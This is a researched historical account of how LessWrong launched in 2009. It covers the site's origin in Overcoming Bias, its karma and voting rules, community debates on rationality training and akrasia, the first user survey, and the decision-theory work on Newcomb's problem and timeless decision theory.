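# The launch of LessWrong, February to December 2009

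## How did LessWrong come out of Overcoming Bias, and how did it work?

LessWrong is a community blog about human rationality, meaning the skill of forming accurate beliefs and reaching one's goals. It opened in February 2009 as an offshoot of an older blog, Overcoming Bias (OB). Readers could write posts, comment on them, and vote posts and comments up or down. LessWrong's About page traces its subject to cognitive psychology, which had exposed dozens of flaws in human reasoning, and to probability theory and decision theory, which supply a mathematical standard for good reasoning.

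Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* lists 21 contributors, taken from an early copy of the blog. One was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University research centre that studied humanity's long-term prospects, including the risk of extinction, until it closed in 2024. Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky were the main contributors, and one reader in 2008 called the blog the "Robin and Eliezer show", with guests. Yudkowsky was a self-taught AI researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit founded in July 2000 that worked on making smarter-than-human machines safe. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

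### The split

By the autumn of 2008 both men wanted to write less. Hanson planned to cut back after a debate with Yudkowsky about AI self-improvement, and Yudkowsky was behind schedule with other work. On 17 November Yudkowsky raised the problem with OB's readers. The blog had more than 250,000 page views a month, and he saw three options for it. Seven good authors could each write one post a week to keep up the daily posts. Readers could write the posts themselves, with votes to sort them and editors to pick the best for a front page. Or the editors could close the blog to new posts and leave the archive online.

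His case for letting readers write rested on one example. OB's most popular post, Kai Chang's story of a professor who put one false statement into every lecture, had come from outside the circle of regular editors. If a tenth of the readers had one story as good as that, the site would have plenty of material, but neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had time to vet it all, so readers would do that by voting. Yudkowsky leaned towards keeping OB going at a slower pace and adding a new site for shorter and lighter posts, and he asked what software could support it. He wanted voting, threaded comments, a quick way to find new comments, and a way for readers to find others who lived nearby and meet them.

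Many who answered saw less of a problem than he did, since they could not keep up with a post a day and would happily have read one a week. Others recommended software, and at least one pointed out that Reddit, a site where users submit links and vote on them, had made its code open source.

Yudkowsky took up that idea, and on 27 January 2009 he announced a sister site built from Reddit's code, tentatively named "Less Wrong". Every post would appear there first, and the chief editors would promote the best ones to OB, which would serve as the new site's front page. In a comment below the announcement, someone, most likely Hanson, described the site as Yudkowsky's project and said that promotion to OB would depend on a post's quality and relevance. Yudkowsky wrote that the editors might separate the two sites again if readers didn't supply good posts. Because Google penalised duplicate pages,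 each promoted post would have had to move from one site to the other, along with its comments.

The plan had changed by the launch. In a note of 26 February, which Rice quotes, Yudkowsky wrote without giving reasons that he, Hanson and Bostrom had revised some of it. LessWrong got its own front page for promoted posts, OB continued as a separate blog, and many of the old OB posts moved to LessWrong as an archive.

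The best date for LessWrong's opening is 26 February 2009, when a test version went live. Visitors could register and comment, but only administrators could post. Ordinary users could publish from 5 March, which is the best date for when the site became a community blog. Someone had registered the domain on 10 December 2008, and the About page followed on 23 February. Wikipedia dates the launch to 1 February, which matches no step in the record. A working site on that day is very unlikely, because at the end of January Yudkowsky still expected one to two weeks of programming. Somebody probably added a day to a source that said only "February 2009".

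### Who backed it

Both FHI and SIAI offered to pay for software in November 2008. LessWrong's About page credits only FHI, and cautions that neither FHI nor Oxford University endorses the views on the site. The surviving text is a later revision, but the credit appears to be old, because someone complained in an undated comment in the launch-era bug thread that the FHI logo did not link to FHI. The same page names Trike Apps as the company that hosted and maintained the site. Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 of "our friends at Tricycle", evidently the same firm, since a faulty search box from that period sent users to a test copy of LessWrong at a Trike address.

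It is not known how much money changed hands or whether Trike charged for its work. FHI lent its name, Trike supplied programmers, and SIAI employed the man who ran the site and wrote much of it. His salary may well have been the largest contribution, though nobody published an account of it. SIAI's absence from the credits also fits the editorial policy at launch, when the site banned discussion of the Singularity for two months, according to *Less Wrong/2009 Articles/Summaries*.

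### Votes and karma

Voting came with the Reddit code. A registered user could vote once on each post or comment, up or down. Each post or comment's score was its upvotes minus its downvotes, and a user's karma was the total score of everything they had written.

Karma acquired a use on 5 March, when Yudkowsky (2009), in *Posting now enabled*, set 20 points as the minimum for publishing a post. He or Hanson could make temporary exceptions. The software automatically upvoted each comment on its author's behalf, so a user could reach the minimum by writing twenty comments that nobody else voted on. One user with 19 points posted a comment asking how downvotes affected karma, and remarked that the comment itself should bring the total to 20. Readers voted it down and up again, and the user joined in and found that people could downvote their own comments. Another reader doubted that such gaming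 mattered, since a cheat could gain only the right to post.

On 8 April, Yudkowsky (2009) announced the end of self-voting in *Zero-based karma coming through*. The change covered only new posts and comments, so early users kept the points they had gained from voting for themselves. In the comments, the programmer, who wrote as wmoore, reported that users could no longer cast more downvotes in total than they had karma points. He wanted to stop people from registering an account and downvoting everything, and under the cap a newcomer with no points could not downvote at all. The cap surprised some ordinary users, and he raised it to four times a user's karma.

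SarahNibs objected that the cap implied nobody wanted to hear what people who read without commenting thought of a bad post. The user thomblake pointed out that it would not stop a determined vandal. Upvotes had no limit, so one person could open several accounts, have them vote each other up, and use the resulting karma for downvotes. Paul Crowley replied that computer scientists had worked on this problem under the name "attack-resistant trust metrics", which include Google's PageRank. LessWrong did not adopt anything that elaborate. Even thomblake wondered whether they were "just chasing ghosts", and MBlume agreed that for the moment they were, since the site was not yet much of a target.

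In the last change of the year, wmoore made each vote on a post count for ten karma points, while a vote on a comment still counted for one. Shortly before, in a December 2009 thread about how the site was run, one user had observed that a funny one-liner could earn as many upvotes as a long promoted essay, so anyone who wanted karma should write only comments. Yudkowsky's post "Karma Changes" was probably about this change. It is dated 22 December in the copy of the site's list of new posts headed by Marcello's *Positive-affect-day-Schelling-point-mas Meetup* (2009).

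The karma an author gained from each net upvote on a post rose from one point to ten, while comments stayed at one. A post with 12 upvotes and 2 downvotes would therefore bring its author 100 karma instead of 10. One user in the December thread asked why they had gained 700 points overnight. If the programmers applied the new weight to old posts, an author with 78 net upvotes on posts would have gained about that much, at nine extra points for each. A critic called the factor of ten too dramatic and suggested two or three, arguing that posts attract more votes than comments anyway because more people read them. The critic also complained that nobody had consulted the users, and wmoore answered that he had carried out his instructions.

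| Rule | March 2009 | After the April changes | End of December 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karma needed to publish a post | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Automatic vote for one's own comment | 1 point | none | none |
| Limit on downvotes | none | equal to karma, then four times karma | four times karma |
| Worth of a vote on a post | 1 point | 1 point | 10 points |
| Worth of a vote on a comment | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |

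The surviving About page differs from the site as it was in 2009 in two ways. It says the site collapsed comments scoring −3 or lower, so that readers had to click to see them. In April 2009, users said the default was to collapse comments scoring below −4, and wmoore confirmed it. The page also describes a discussion area, open to anyone with two points, for material not ready for a full post. That area was added later. In December 2009 a user was still listing the various open threads and concluding that the site needed a forum.

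A bug made some negative karma scores appear as huge positive numbers. A user who had received only downvotes for proposing a new name for karma saw a score of 4,294,967,293 instead of −3. In early March, John_Maxwell_IV guessed the cause in the comments on Yudkowsky's post: the software was storing karma as an unsigned integer, which can't be negative. With 32 binary digits, such a counter runs from 0 to 4,294,967,295 and then returns to zero, like the mileage counter in an old car. Counting back three from zero therefore gives 4,294,967,293. Another account showed 2³² + 437, which is more than 32 binary digits can hold, so some part of the system must have stored the wrapped number in a larger field and kept adding votes to it.

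### The editors and the wiki

Editors, rather than votes, decided what casual visitors saw, because the front page carried only promoted posts. According to the later About page, the editors chose posts for new content, clear argument, good writing, popularity and importance. In 2009 Yudkowsky made most of the choices. A user in the April debate on voting said that promotion greatly affected a post's score, because unpromoted posts never reached the home page. Votes and editorial judgement were therefore not independent measures of quality, since high scores were partly a result of promotion and popularity was one of the grounds for promoting a post.

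Yudkowsky's rules on subject matter were less strict. When thomblake asked what counted as on-topic, Yudkowsky was willing to let votes decide, but he warned readers not to upvote "rational" arguments for a pet cause just because they shared it. He said they should demand more enlightenment from a post the further its topic was from rationality. Some resentment of the editor still built up. On 17 December, the user PeterS published a post accusing him of inconsistent behaviour. It scored 4 from 34 votes, so voters were split almost evenly.

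It is less clear when the wiki began. Rice dates it to 12 March, based on the history of one of its pages. But according to the LessWrong Wiki's own list of the year's posts, users were still discussing a "Rationalist Wiki" in April, and Yudkowsky announced in May that wiki.lesswrong.com was live. The administrators had copied its contents from an earlier wiki on Wikia, a free hosting service, so the March date may be that of the earlier wiki. In April, Yudkowsky proposed using the wiki for concepts. The list links many posts to the terms they introduced or discussed, so a newcomer could look up an idea without reading several years of blog posts in order.

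### What was a vote supposed to mean?

Some readers had distrusted voting before the site existed. Answering Yudkowsky's question of November 2008, several cited Digg, Reddit and Slashdot as warnings. They argued that such sites drift towards groupthink and the lowest common denominator as they grow, and one reader predicted mob rule. Some preferred human moderators, a small joining fee or full anonymity. The defenders of voting had one good counterexample in Hacker News, a programmers' forum with votes and a decent standard of discussion, though a sceptic attributed that standard to the site's obscurity.

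When LessWrong opened, its users had not agreed on what a vote meant. In April, CannibalSmith's *Positivist's guide to voting* proposed that users upvote what they want to see at the top of the page and downvote what they don't. A critic pointed out that most comments don't belong at the top, so if everyone followed the rule, most comments would be hidden. For example, if 40 out of 100 voters wanted a comment near the top, its score would be 40 − 60 = −20, far below the threshold at which the site hid comments.

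Actual voters seem to have been gentler. One participant distinguished hard votes, which push a comment's score as far as possible in one direction, from soft votes, which only correct a score that looks too high or too low. A soft voter will raise a comment from −1 to 0 but not from 5 to 6. If many people vote softly, the final score depends on the order in which they vote and is a poor measure of how many liked the comment.

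It was also unclear whether a vote should signal agreement. In the thread for bugs and requested features, a user complained that people voted up what they agreed with, and said this would discourage new ideas and drive away visitors who saw a page of highly rated comments for one side. The proposed remedy was to have two votes, one on whether a comment was well argued and one on whether the voter agreed. The argument was that even users who tried to be fair would benefit from seeing that many others thought a comment they agreed with was badly argued. In the April debate an administrator, apparently Yudkowsky, called the suggestion brilliant and was inclined to adopt it. The obstacle was a shortage of programmers, as Tricycle had other work and the site was appealing for volunteers who knew Python.

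Votes also influenced other votes. Kaj Sotala, a regular commenter, said in March that he had upvoted a comment he found unremarkable just because it already had a high score. Another user, Marcello, wrote a browser script to counter this influence. The "anti-kibitzer" hid the author and score of every comment until the reader chose to reveal them, and the programmers later built it into the site as a setting. About ten years later, in *LessWrong v2.0 Anti-Kibitzer (hides comment authors and vote counts)*, Marcello wrote that its purpose was to judge ideas by their content and not by their author or popularity. When he first used it, he mistook several other people's comments for Yudkowsky's and found good arguments from users he had dismissed as trolls. This is one user's account, but if a name alone could lead a careful reader to dismiss a sound argument, it could also affect how he voted.

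Yudkowsky thought too little downvoting was a greater danger than too much. In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, an April 2009 post from "The Craft and the Community", his sequence on building groups of rationalists, he argued that good online communities die because their members are too scrupulous to defend them. A fool joins an interesting conversation, and the others put up with it because exclusion looks like censorship. The conversation gets a little worse, the people with the highest standards leave first, and what remains attracts more fools. Ordinary readers can interrupt this process on a site with voting, and he urged them to do so by downvoting.

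He based the argument on his experience of online communities and offered no systematic evidence. He also assumed that voters can tell a fool from a dissenter, which the advocates of a separate agreement vote doubted. By December, voters were not keeping up with the downvoting. A moderator, evidently Yudkowsky again, proposed to delete every comment by a user he considered a pure troll. He wrote that he would have preferred readers to vote each one down to −4, but they lacked the "constant vigilance". One reader objected that the user made a good training dummy and that his threads did no harm once the site had collapsed them.

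### Did karma improve the comments?

In 2010 several LessWrong users agreed that the comments on OB had become much worse than LessWrong's. One, who dated the decline almost to the day LessWrong opened, first suspected OB's lack of karma, but rejected the idea because OB had no karma in Yudkowsky's time either, and its comments had been good. The better explanation was that most of the good commenters were Yudkowsky's readers and had left with him.

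The change of authors better explains what happened to OB, because the voting system there stayed the same. That doesn't show whether karma helped LessWrong. Another user remembered plenty of bad comments on the old OB and credited karma and compulsory registration with an improvement. But the old OB was already moderated. Its editors deleted comments, and in January 2009 Yudkowsky told one persistent critic that he looked forward to downvoting him instead. Karma therefore replaced an existing filter, so comparing the two sites cannot isolate its effect.

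The two sites also covered different subjects. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote about medicine, status and relations between the sexes, topics on which casual readers have opinions, and links from elsewhere brought in angry strangers. LessWrong's long technical posts put such visitors off. One participant added that LessWrong's own comments had got worse by 2010, and blamed a shortage of posts by Yudkowsky and a few other prominent writers. Karma was still in use then, so if he was right, it could not maintain the quality of comments without them. These participants had all chosen LessWrong over Overcoming Bias, which makes their ranking of the two sites suspect, but their accounts suggest that the writers mattered more to the quality of comments than the voting did.

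## Who wrote and read LessWrong in 2009, and what did they say about rationality?

Yudkowsky set the site's first big topic with "The Craft and the Community", a sequence that ran through March and April 2009. He asked how a group could turn rationality into a skill they teach, practise and test. Other writers soon questioned whether such a skill would do anyone much good.

### Rationality as a martial art

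In *A Sense That More Is Possible* (13 March 2009), Yudkowsky asked why the world had schools for martial arts but none for rationality. Self-described rationalists seemed to him like ordinary people, perhaps a little cleverer than average, with "one more hobbyhorse to ride". He wrote that they had less systematic training in thinking than a first-degree black belt had in hitting people. He claimed real skill only at untangling confused ideas, and compared his grasp of the rest to a casual street fighter's.

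Yudkowsky gave three reasons: few people thought of rationality as something to train and test, it was hard to tell whether training had worked, and rationalists worked badly in groups. In existing experiments, researchers typically taught students about a single bias for an hour and tested them two weeks later. He wanted an experiment in which half the students took one three-month course and half took another, and researchers surveyed them all five years later.

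Yudkowsky feared that teachers of rationality would win followers by charisma if they had no way to test their methods. Fighters do have a test, because they know when they have hit someone, and schools that compete soon find out whose methods work. He saw the problem in martial arts schools that no longer fought anyone and in the rival schools of psychotherapy. LessWrong's *The Craft and the Community*, a summary of the sequence, says that psychotherapy has no experimental verification. This is overstated, since LessWrong's *Rationality Verification*, a page on the site's wiki, mentions experiments that compared the schools and found no discernible difference. But those experiments still support his worry, because new schools could apparently flourish without working better than the old ones.

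On 15 March, in *Three Levels of Rationality Verification* (2009), Yudkowsky sorted possible tests of rationality by their use. A reputational test, such as running a hedge fund, shows whether a teacher can succeed at something real, but not which of the teacher's methods caused the success. An experimental test compares many students assigned at random to different methods. It can be crude because errors average out. With 100 students in a group, the random error in the group's average is a tenth of the error in one student's score. An organizational test certifies one person for a job or a degree, so it must be accurate for that person and hard to cheat on. Asking people to rate their happiness from one to ten works well enough in research, but if a hedge fund used the ratings to choose whom to hire, applicants would soon all answer ten.

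Yudkowsky had no good test of rationality and asked readers to invent one. A reader commenting on his earlier post suggested testing students for known biases, for example by showing them balanced evidence on a political question and checking whether they became more certain of their original view.

Yudkowsky devoted a post on 20 March, "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate", to the complaint about groups. He had once run an online fundraising appeal for a nonprofit. Donations came in at once, some with warm private notes, but on the mailing lists only people who refused to give explained themselves, so each donor saw many objections and no sign that anyone else had donated. By contrast, members of his childhood synagogue had called out their pledges from their seats. Yudkowsky concluded that atheists, programmers and similar nonconformists are too proud of disagreeing, and that a school of rationality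 should also teach them to agree aloud. One reader admitted that agreeing with him felt sycophantic, and considered programming a feature to list the members who agreed with a comment.

The story explains how silence can mislead donors. It is weaker as evidence that rationalists cooperate worse than other people, because Yudkowsky compared an online appeal with a face-to-face one.

### Did anyone need the training?

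Hanson, in *Rational Me or We?* (2009), criticised the comparison of rationality to a martial art. Martial arts help someone who expects to be alone and unarmed in a dark alley, he argued, but most people stay safe by living in peaceful neighbourhoods and paying others to learn to fight. He wanted rationalists to pursue truth in the same way, through institutions that reward people for improving a shared estimate. One example is a prediction market, where traders bet on whether an event will happen and the price serves as a forecast.

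One commenter on *Rational Me or We?* replied that rationality is more like first aid. Paramedics are better at it, but a bystander who knows how to restart a heart can do more good because the bystander is already there. The user patrissimo objected more strongly in *Individual Rationality Is a Matter of Life and Death* (2009), writing that unclear thinking had put his life at serious risk at least twice, and that self-control matters far more in poker than reading opponents. A commenter replied that total irrationality can certainly kill, but that an educated person who skips the techniques of Overcoming Bias runs few extra risks. This objection is fair, because patrissimo's near-misses show that careless thinking can be dangerous, but not how much of that danger training would prevent.

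Hanson also argued, in "Most Rationalists Are Elsewhere" (dated 29 March on LessWrong), that a healthy site would often respond to posts on other sites and expect replies. He worried that users would focus on LessWrong itself because they could earn karma only there.

The best-known objection came on 9 April from Yvain, whose posts LessWrong now lists under the name Scott Alexander. Yudkowsky had just proposed that teachers of rationality should also be successful at something else. Yvain (2009), in *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great*, replied that there was almost no evidence that the training led to success. He used "extreme rationality" to mean techniques beyond those of an intelligent, scientifically literate person, and he was asking about benefits such as money, status and scientific discovery, not clearer thinking for its own sake. He noted that when a user had asked readers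 how they had benefited, only a handful answered, and few of the benefits were practical. He added that the followers of Alfred Korzybski, who had taught a system for clearer thinking decades earlier, had not produced an unusual number of geniuses, and that Newton had done very well without knowing any formal theory of rationality.

Yvain guessed that the correlation between extreme rationality and success was about 0.1. If so, differences in extreme rationality would account for only about 1% of the variation in success (0.1² = 0.01). He thought the main obstacle was akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, as in procrastination. He compared willpower to the scarcest ingredient in a chemical reaction, where adding more of the others produces nothing extra.

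Yvain proposed an experiment in which readers would spend a week or a month counting their conscious decisions, noting which ones they made rationally, and marking those where the special techniques had at least a one-in-three chance of changing the outcome. Then they would record whether they had followed through. He had tried this for a few days and found that he almost never used the techniques. He admitted that the experiment had poor controls, since keeping count would itself make people more deliberate.

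One long reply listed mistakes that take little willpower to fix. For example, people spend years training for a job because of the money without looking up what it pays or how likely they are to get it. This is a good counterexample to Yvain's claim about willpower, but people may not need special training to look up a salary.

badger (2009), in *Extreme Rationality: It Could Be Great*, accepted much of Yvain's case and counselled patience. Mathematics and physics had grown by alternating between theory and application, and LessWrong was still collecting its theory, which badger put at about junior high school level. Experts need roughly ten years or 10,000 hours of practice, and Overcoming Bias had existed only since 2006. Yudkowsky added in the comments that people might have to grow up with the material, in which case master rationalists could start to appear in about five years. AlexU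 doubted that rationality was the kind of thing each generation could build on, and compared an "Art of rationality" to an art of breathing.

Patience is reasonable advice for a new field, but it delays finding out whether a method works, because one that takes ten years to work looks the same in its first year as one that never will. Years later, a commenter on *A Sense That More Is Possible* listed several attempts, including the Center for Applied Rationality, to build the school Yudkowsky had imagined, and judged that the idea had not aged well.

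Yudkowsky ended the sequence with some regret, writing in "Less Meta" on 26 April that it had encouraged conversation about conversation and made present achievements look small compared with grand dreams.

### Yvain's essays and other contributions

Yvain's other posts were mostly about smaller tools for thinking. In "The Least Convenient Possible World", from March, he asked whether a doctor may kill a healthy traveller to save ten patients with the traveller's organs. A friend had said no, because the patients' bodies would probably reject the organs. The objection was biologically sound, but it let the friend avoid the moral question. Yvain suggested imagining a world in which every such excuse fails, such as one where all the organs are compatible, and then answering the question.

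Yvain's "Generalizing From One Example", from April, begins with the nineteenth-century scientist Francis Galton, who asked people how vividly they could picture things. Some saw clear mental images and others saw none, and both groups had assumed that everyone else was like them. Yvain thought people make the same mistake about personality and taste, and the error became known on the site as the typical mind fallacy. In "Beware Trivial Inconveniences", from May, he observed that China's internet censorship works because a small nuisance stops most people, even though anyone with a little technical knowledge can get around it.

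Yudkowsky ended his sequences in late April, and other users wrote most of the later posts on the LessWrong Wiki's list for the year. Several of these users questioned what reasoning is for. Anna Salamon, who worked with SIAI, had already compared reasoning to hand-washing in March, because someone who checks a claim before repeating it also protects other people. In September, PhilGoetz argued in "Reason as memetic immune disorder" that people who grow up in a religion learn to ignore its most dangerous commands, while converts and strict reasoners lack that immunity and may act on them. In December, Kaj Sotala asked whether human biases are defects, since a perfect reasoner would need impossible amounts of computation and a mind that takes shortcuts may be using its limited computing power well. Alicorn's "Wanting to Want" dealt with desires about one's own desires, such as a smoker's wish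 not to crave cigarettes.

The user komponisto applied the site's methods to a current case. In December 2009 an Italian court convicted the American student Amanda Knox and Raffaele Sollecito of murdering Knox's flatmate, Meredith Kercher. "You Be the Jury" asked readers to read the arguments on both sides and state their probabilities of guilt. komponisto's follow-up, "The Amanda Knox Test", argued that strong physical evidence pointed to another man, Rudy Guede, and that because his guilt explained the crime, there was little reason to suspect the other two. Italy's highest court definitively acquitted Knox and Sollecito in 2015, years after LessWrong users had recorded their estimates, though one case cannot validate a method.

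### Akrasia

Yudkowsky had conceded in March that willpower was a gap in his teaching. He called the fight against akrasia an art of "kicking", which he had not learned, as opposed to the "punching" he taught. On 29 March Paul Crowley offered readers a theory of the problem in "Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics". It came from the psychiatrist George Ainslie, who held that people discount future rewards along a hyperbola:

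V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, k measures impatience, and V is how much the reward is worth to the person now. Suppose k is 1 per day, and someone can have 50 now or 80 in two days. The 50 is worth 50, but the 80 is worth only 80/3 = 26.7, so the person takes the 50. Ten days earlier, the 50 is worth 50/11 = 4.55 and the 80 is worth 80/13 = 6.15, so the person prefers the 80. They sincerely plan to wait, but change their mind when the smaller reward is about two and a third days away.

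This reversal depends on the shape of the curve. Someone who discounted every reward by the same percentage per day would never switch, because ten extra days would shrink both values by the same factor. On Ainslie's account, a person whose preferences reverse is bargaining with their future selves, and can win by limiting those selves' choices in advance.

The formula also gives the penalty needed to change the choice. Taking the 50 now beats waiting by 23.3, so an immediate fine of 24 would be enough. A fine due in two days would have to exceed 70, because the person discounts the fine as well.

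Members proposed many remedies for procrastination. The user dreeves, who described himself as a pathological procrastinator, tied weight loss to a financial commitment. Yudkowsky got out of bed by counting down from ten, so he only had to decide to start counting. In November patrissimo recommended structured procrastination, which means doing useful tasks to avoid one that seems more important. Vladimir_Golovin opened a thread in May for people to share their tricks.

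The evidence was mostly personal, and Yudkowsky explained in April why that was a problem. The Shangri-La diet worked very well for some people and failed for others, including him. It was not supposed to need willpower, so nobody could blame those failures on weak character. He thought remedies for akrasia were just as unpredictable, and warned that someone who finds the one method in twenty that works for them will recommend it far too confidently. For example, if each method helps a random 5% of people, someone who tries twenty has about a 64% chance of finding at least one that works, but each method they recommend will still help only one person in twenty.

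Some users wanted better evidence for self-help advice. In late May patrissimo asked whether announcing a goal in public might make people less likely to achieve it, and in August gworley asked for help designing a survey on akrasia. Sotala wondered in July whether such advice belonged on LessWrong, since plenty of self-help sites already existed.

### Who answered the survey?

In May 2009 Yvain published *Survey Results*, the site's first survey of its users. The 166 respondents were volunteers. On average, they had been part of the community for 13.6 months, counting time on Overcoming Bias, and spent about half an hour a day on the site. There were 160 men (96.4%) and five women, and one person did not say. The median age was 25. Of the 158 who gave their race, 148 were white, and 134 of the 164 with readable answers on religion were atheists who did not consider themselves spiritual.

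Of the 138 people who gave usable answers on politics, 45% were libertarians, 38.4% liberals, 12.3% socialists and 4.3% conservatives. If none of the other 28 respondents was a libertarian, libertarians made up 37% of all respondents.

Many respondents took seriously the idea of cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that an average person frozen at the time would be revived. Only three had signed up, while 99 were still considering it. Those 99 seem to have been procrastinating, though some may have thought a 10% chance wasn't worth the price.

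Volunteers are probably keener than the average reader, so the survey describes active users better than it describes the whole audience. Some answers are also hard to believe. The median self-reported IQ was 141.5, a score that only about three people in a thousand reach on a standard test. Yvain warned readers about this figure and about his correlations. He had run a couple of hundred, and about ten would look significant by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold. Respondents judged their own accuracy well on one question. On average they were 27% sure that they had dated Edison's light bulb patent to within five years, and 30% of them had, although several may have looked it up.

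A second survey in 2011 drew 1,090 respondents, and the median age was again 25. Many results were similar to those of the first survey, which Yvain took as a sign that the first had captured the community's real opinions. A reader objected that a site attracts newcomers who resemble its existing members, so an early skew can persist.

### The dispute over gender

Users had discussed the shortage of women before the survey measured it. In April Yudkowsky suggested nine possible causes, each with a possible remedy. Some of the men also liked to discuss "pickup", advice on seducing women. One commenter on *A Sense That More Is Possible* recommended it to rationalists because "it wins", and another replied that the best objections to it concerned lies and manipulation.

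On 19 July Alicorn published "Sayeth the Girl", which linked to the survey. She objected to comments that treated women as prizes, like money or status, and asked the men to stop writing as if no women were reading. Several replies followed within days. Yudkowsky suspected that the comments really offended because they addressed a closed group of men, which signalled to any woman present that she was an outsider. Wei Dai, another regular, proposed that people take offence when a remark lowers their status. Under both explanations, a comment can offend even if its writer had no hostile intent.

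The survey could not show whether such comments drove women away, because women who had left did not answer it. By 2011 men made up 89% of respondents. At that rate, about 18 of the 166 people in the 2009 survey would not have been men. The actual number was at most six, so the change was probably not due to chance. The dispute may have improved how people wrote, but the audience had also changed. Of the 2011 respondents, 18% had come to the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which he began after 2009.

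## What decision theory was worked out on LessWrong in 2009?

Yudkowsky held that rationality means winning, or getting what one wants, rather than reasoning in a way that sounds sensible. Newcomb's problem is the standard example of a conflict between the two in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

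A being that reliably predicts people's choices, whom LessWrong users call Omega, offers someone two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. The person may take both boxes or only box B. If Omega predicted that the person would take only box B, it has already put $1,000,000 in it. Otherwise, it has left box B empty.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both boxes. As the philosopher James Joyce (2009) put it in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, agents should choose acts that cause good outcomes, even if those acts are signs of bad outcomes they don't cause. Taking both boxes is a sign that box B is empty, but doesn't cause it to be empty. If q is the probability that box B is full, taking only box B is worth $1,000,000q, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

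Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the choice as evidence. If Omega is right 99% of the time, a person who takes only box B can expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. One who takes both can expect 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking only box B, or "one-boxing".

EDT also goes wrong in another problem. If a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless, someone who follows EDT will still avoid smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Yudkowsky thought this even crazier than taking both boxes. Both theories fail in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a selfish driver who reads faces well finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert. The driver will take the hitchhiker to town only in return for a promise of $100 on arrival. Neither theory gives the hitchhiker any reason to pay once in town, so the driver,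 who can see this, leaves the hitchhiker in the desert.

### Counterfactual mugging

In March, *Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) posed a harder puzzle. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks a person for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the person $10,000, but only if it predicts that they would have paid on tails. Omega is honest, and it now reports that the coin landed tails.

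Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing. After tails, paying only loses the person $100. Nesov ruled out the easy reasons for paying by specifying that Omega will never return, that the person had no chance to sign a binding contract beforehand, and that the coin lands the same way in nearly every parallel world, so hardly any other version of the person collects the $10,000.

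One commenter defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed the other way. Omega arrives and explains that it would have handed over $10,000, but its simulation of the person refused to pay. The commenter argued that anyone would then wish to be the sort of person who pays, which means paying when asked. Another user replied that the coin had already landed and that paying could not change the result.

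A third commenter invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If No-mega turns up with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. This is a good objection to habitually paying strangers who tell such stories, but it matters less in Nesov's puzzle, where Omega has appeared and nobody has any reason to expect No-mega.

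According to a later comment, someone named Korff thought of a version of the problem before Nesov, and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported Korff's work in 2007. In the May *Survey Results*, which cover only volunteers, 53 of 124 respondents (42.7%) said they would pay Omega, and 71 said they would refuse.

### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky had a theory that handled Newcomb's problem, but he had not written it up. In *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009), a July post, he said that explaining it would take a long sequence, which was not his top priority unless someone let him do a PhD on it. He asked for help with the cases the theory could not handle. A commenter, evidently Wei Dai, compared the request to Einstein asking for help with the temperature of black holes before publishing general relativity. On 13 August Dai published his own theory, and six days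 later Yudkowsky (2009) summarised his in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*.

The summary begins with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. An observer may know exactly how each machine works and still not know the answer. If the display on Mars shows 56,088, the observer can conclude that the one on Venus does too, although no signal has passed between them. A standard causal diagram can't represent this, because it implies that someone who knows the full initial state of both machines can learn nothing about one from the other. To fix this, Yudkowsky added a point to the diagram for the result of the abstract calculation, with arrows to both displays.

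An agent that follows timeless decision theory (TDT) treats its own decision as a point of this kind. It chooses as if it were fixing the output of the computation it runs, along with everything that depends on that output, including copies and simulations of itself. In symbols, it picks the action A that maximises

Σ U(O) × P(O, if this computation were to output A)

where O ranges over the possible outcomes and U(O) is the value of each. CDT has a similar formula, but a CDT agent imagines changing only its physical act.

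In Newcomb's problem, Omega's prediction depends on the same computation as the agent's choice. If the computation outputs "one box", Omega has predicted one box and the agent gets $1,000,000. If it outputs "two boxes", the agent gets $1,000. A TDT agent therefore takes one box. It also pays Parfit's driver, whose judgement depends on what the agent will decide in town. But it smokes in the lesion case, because the lesion doesn't depend on the decision.

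The same reasoning leads to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. In a version from the comments on Yudkowsky's summary, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. A CDT agent defects, because defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does. But a TDT agent playing against an exact copy of itself knows that both will make the same move. The only possible results are 5 each or 1 each, so it cooperates.

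Yvain's survey had asked about this game before either theory appeared. Of 133 respondents, 96 (72.2%) would cooperate with another LessWrong reader, but only 42% of 126 would cooperate with a robot that cared only about making paperclips. Many of the cooperators probably relied on goodwill, or on the belief that another reader would think as they did. TDT doesn't recommend cooperating with everyone either, since the robot's move may be unrelated to one's own.

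Yudkowsky wanted a decision theory that an AI able to rewrite its own code would have no reason to replace, a property he called reflective consistency. An AI that started with CDT would replace it if it expected to face problems like these. He estimated that TDT solved 95% of the problems of this type that he had seen in the literature. But he admitted that he had no complete method for drawing the diagram when one computation reasons about another without simulating it, or when two computations are merely similar, which is a large gap because two people are never exact copies.

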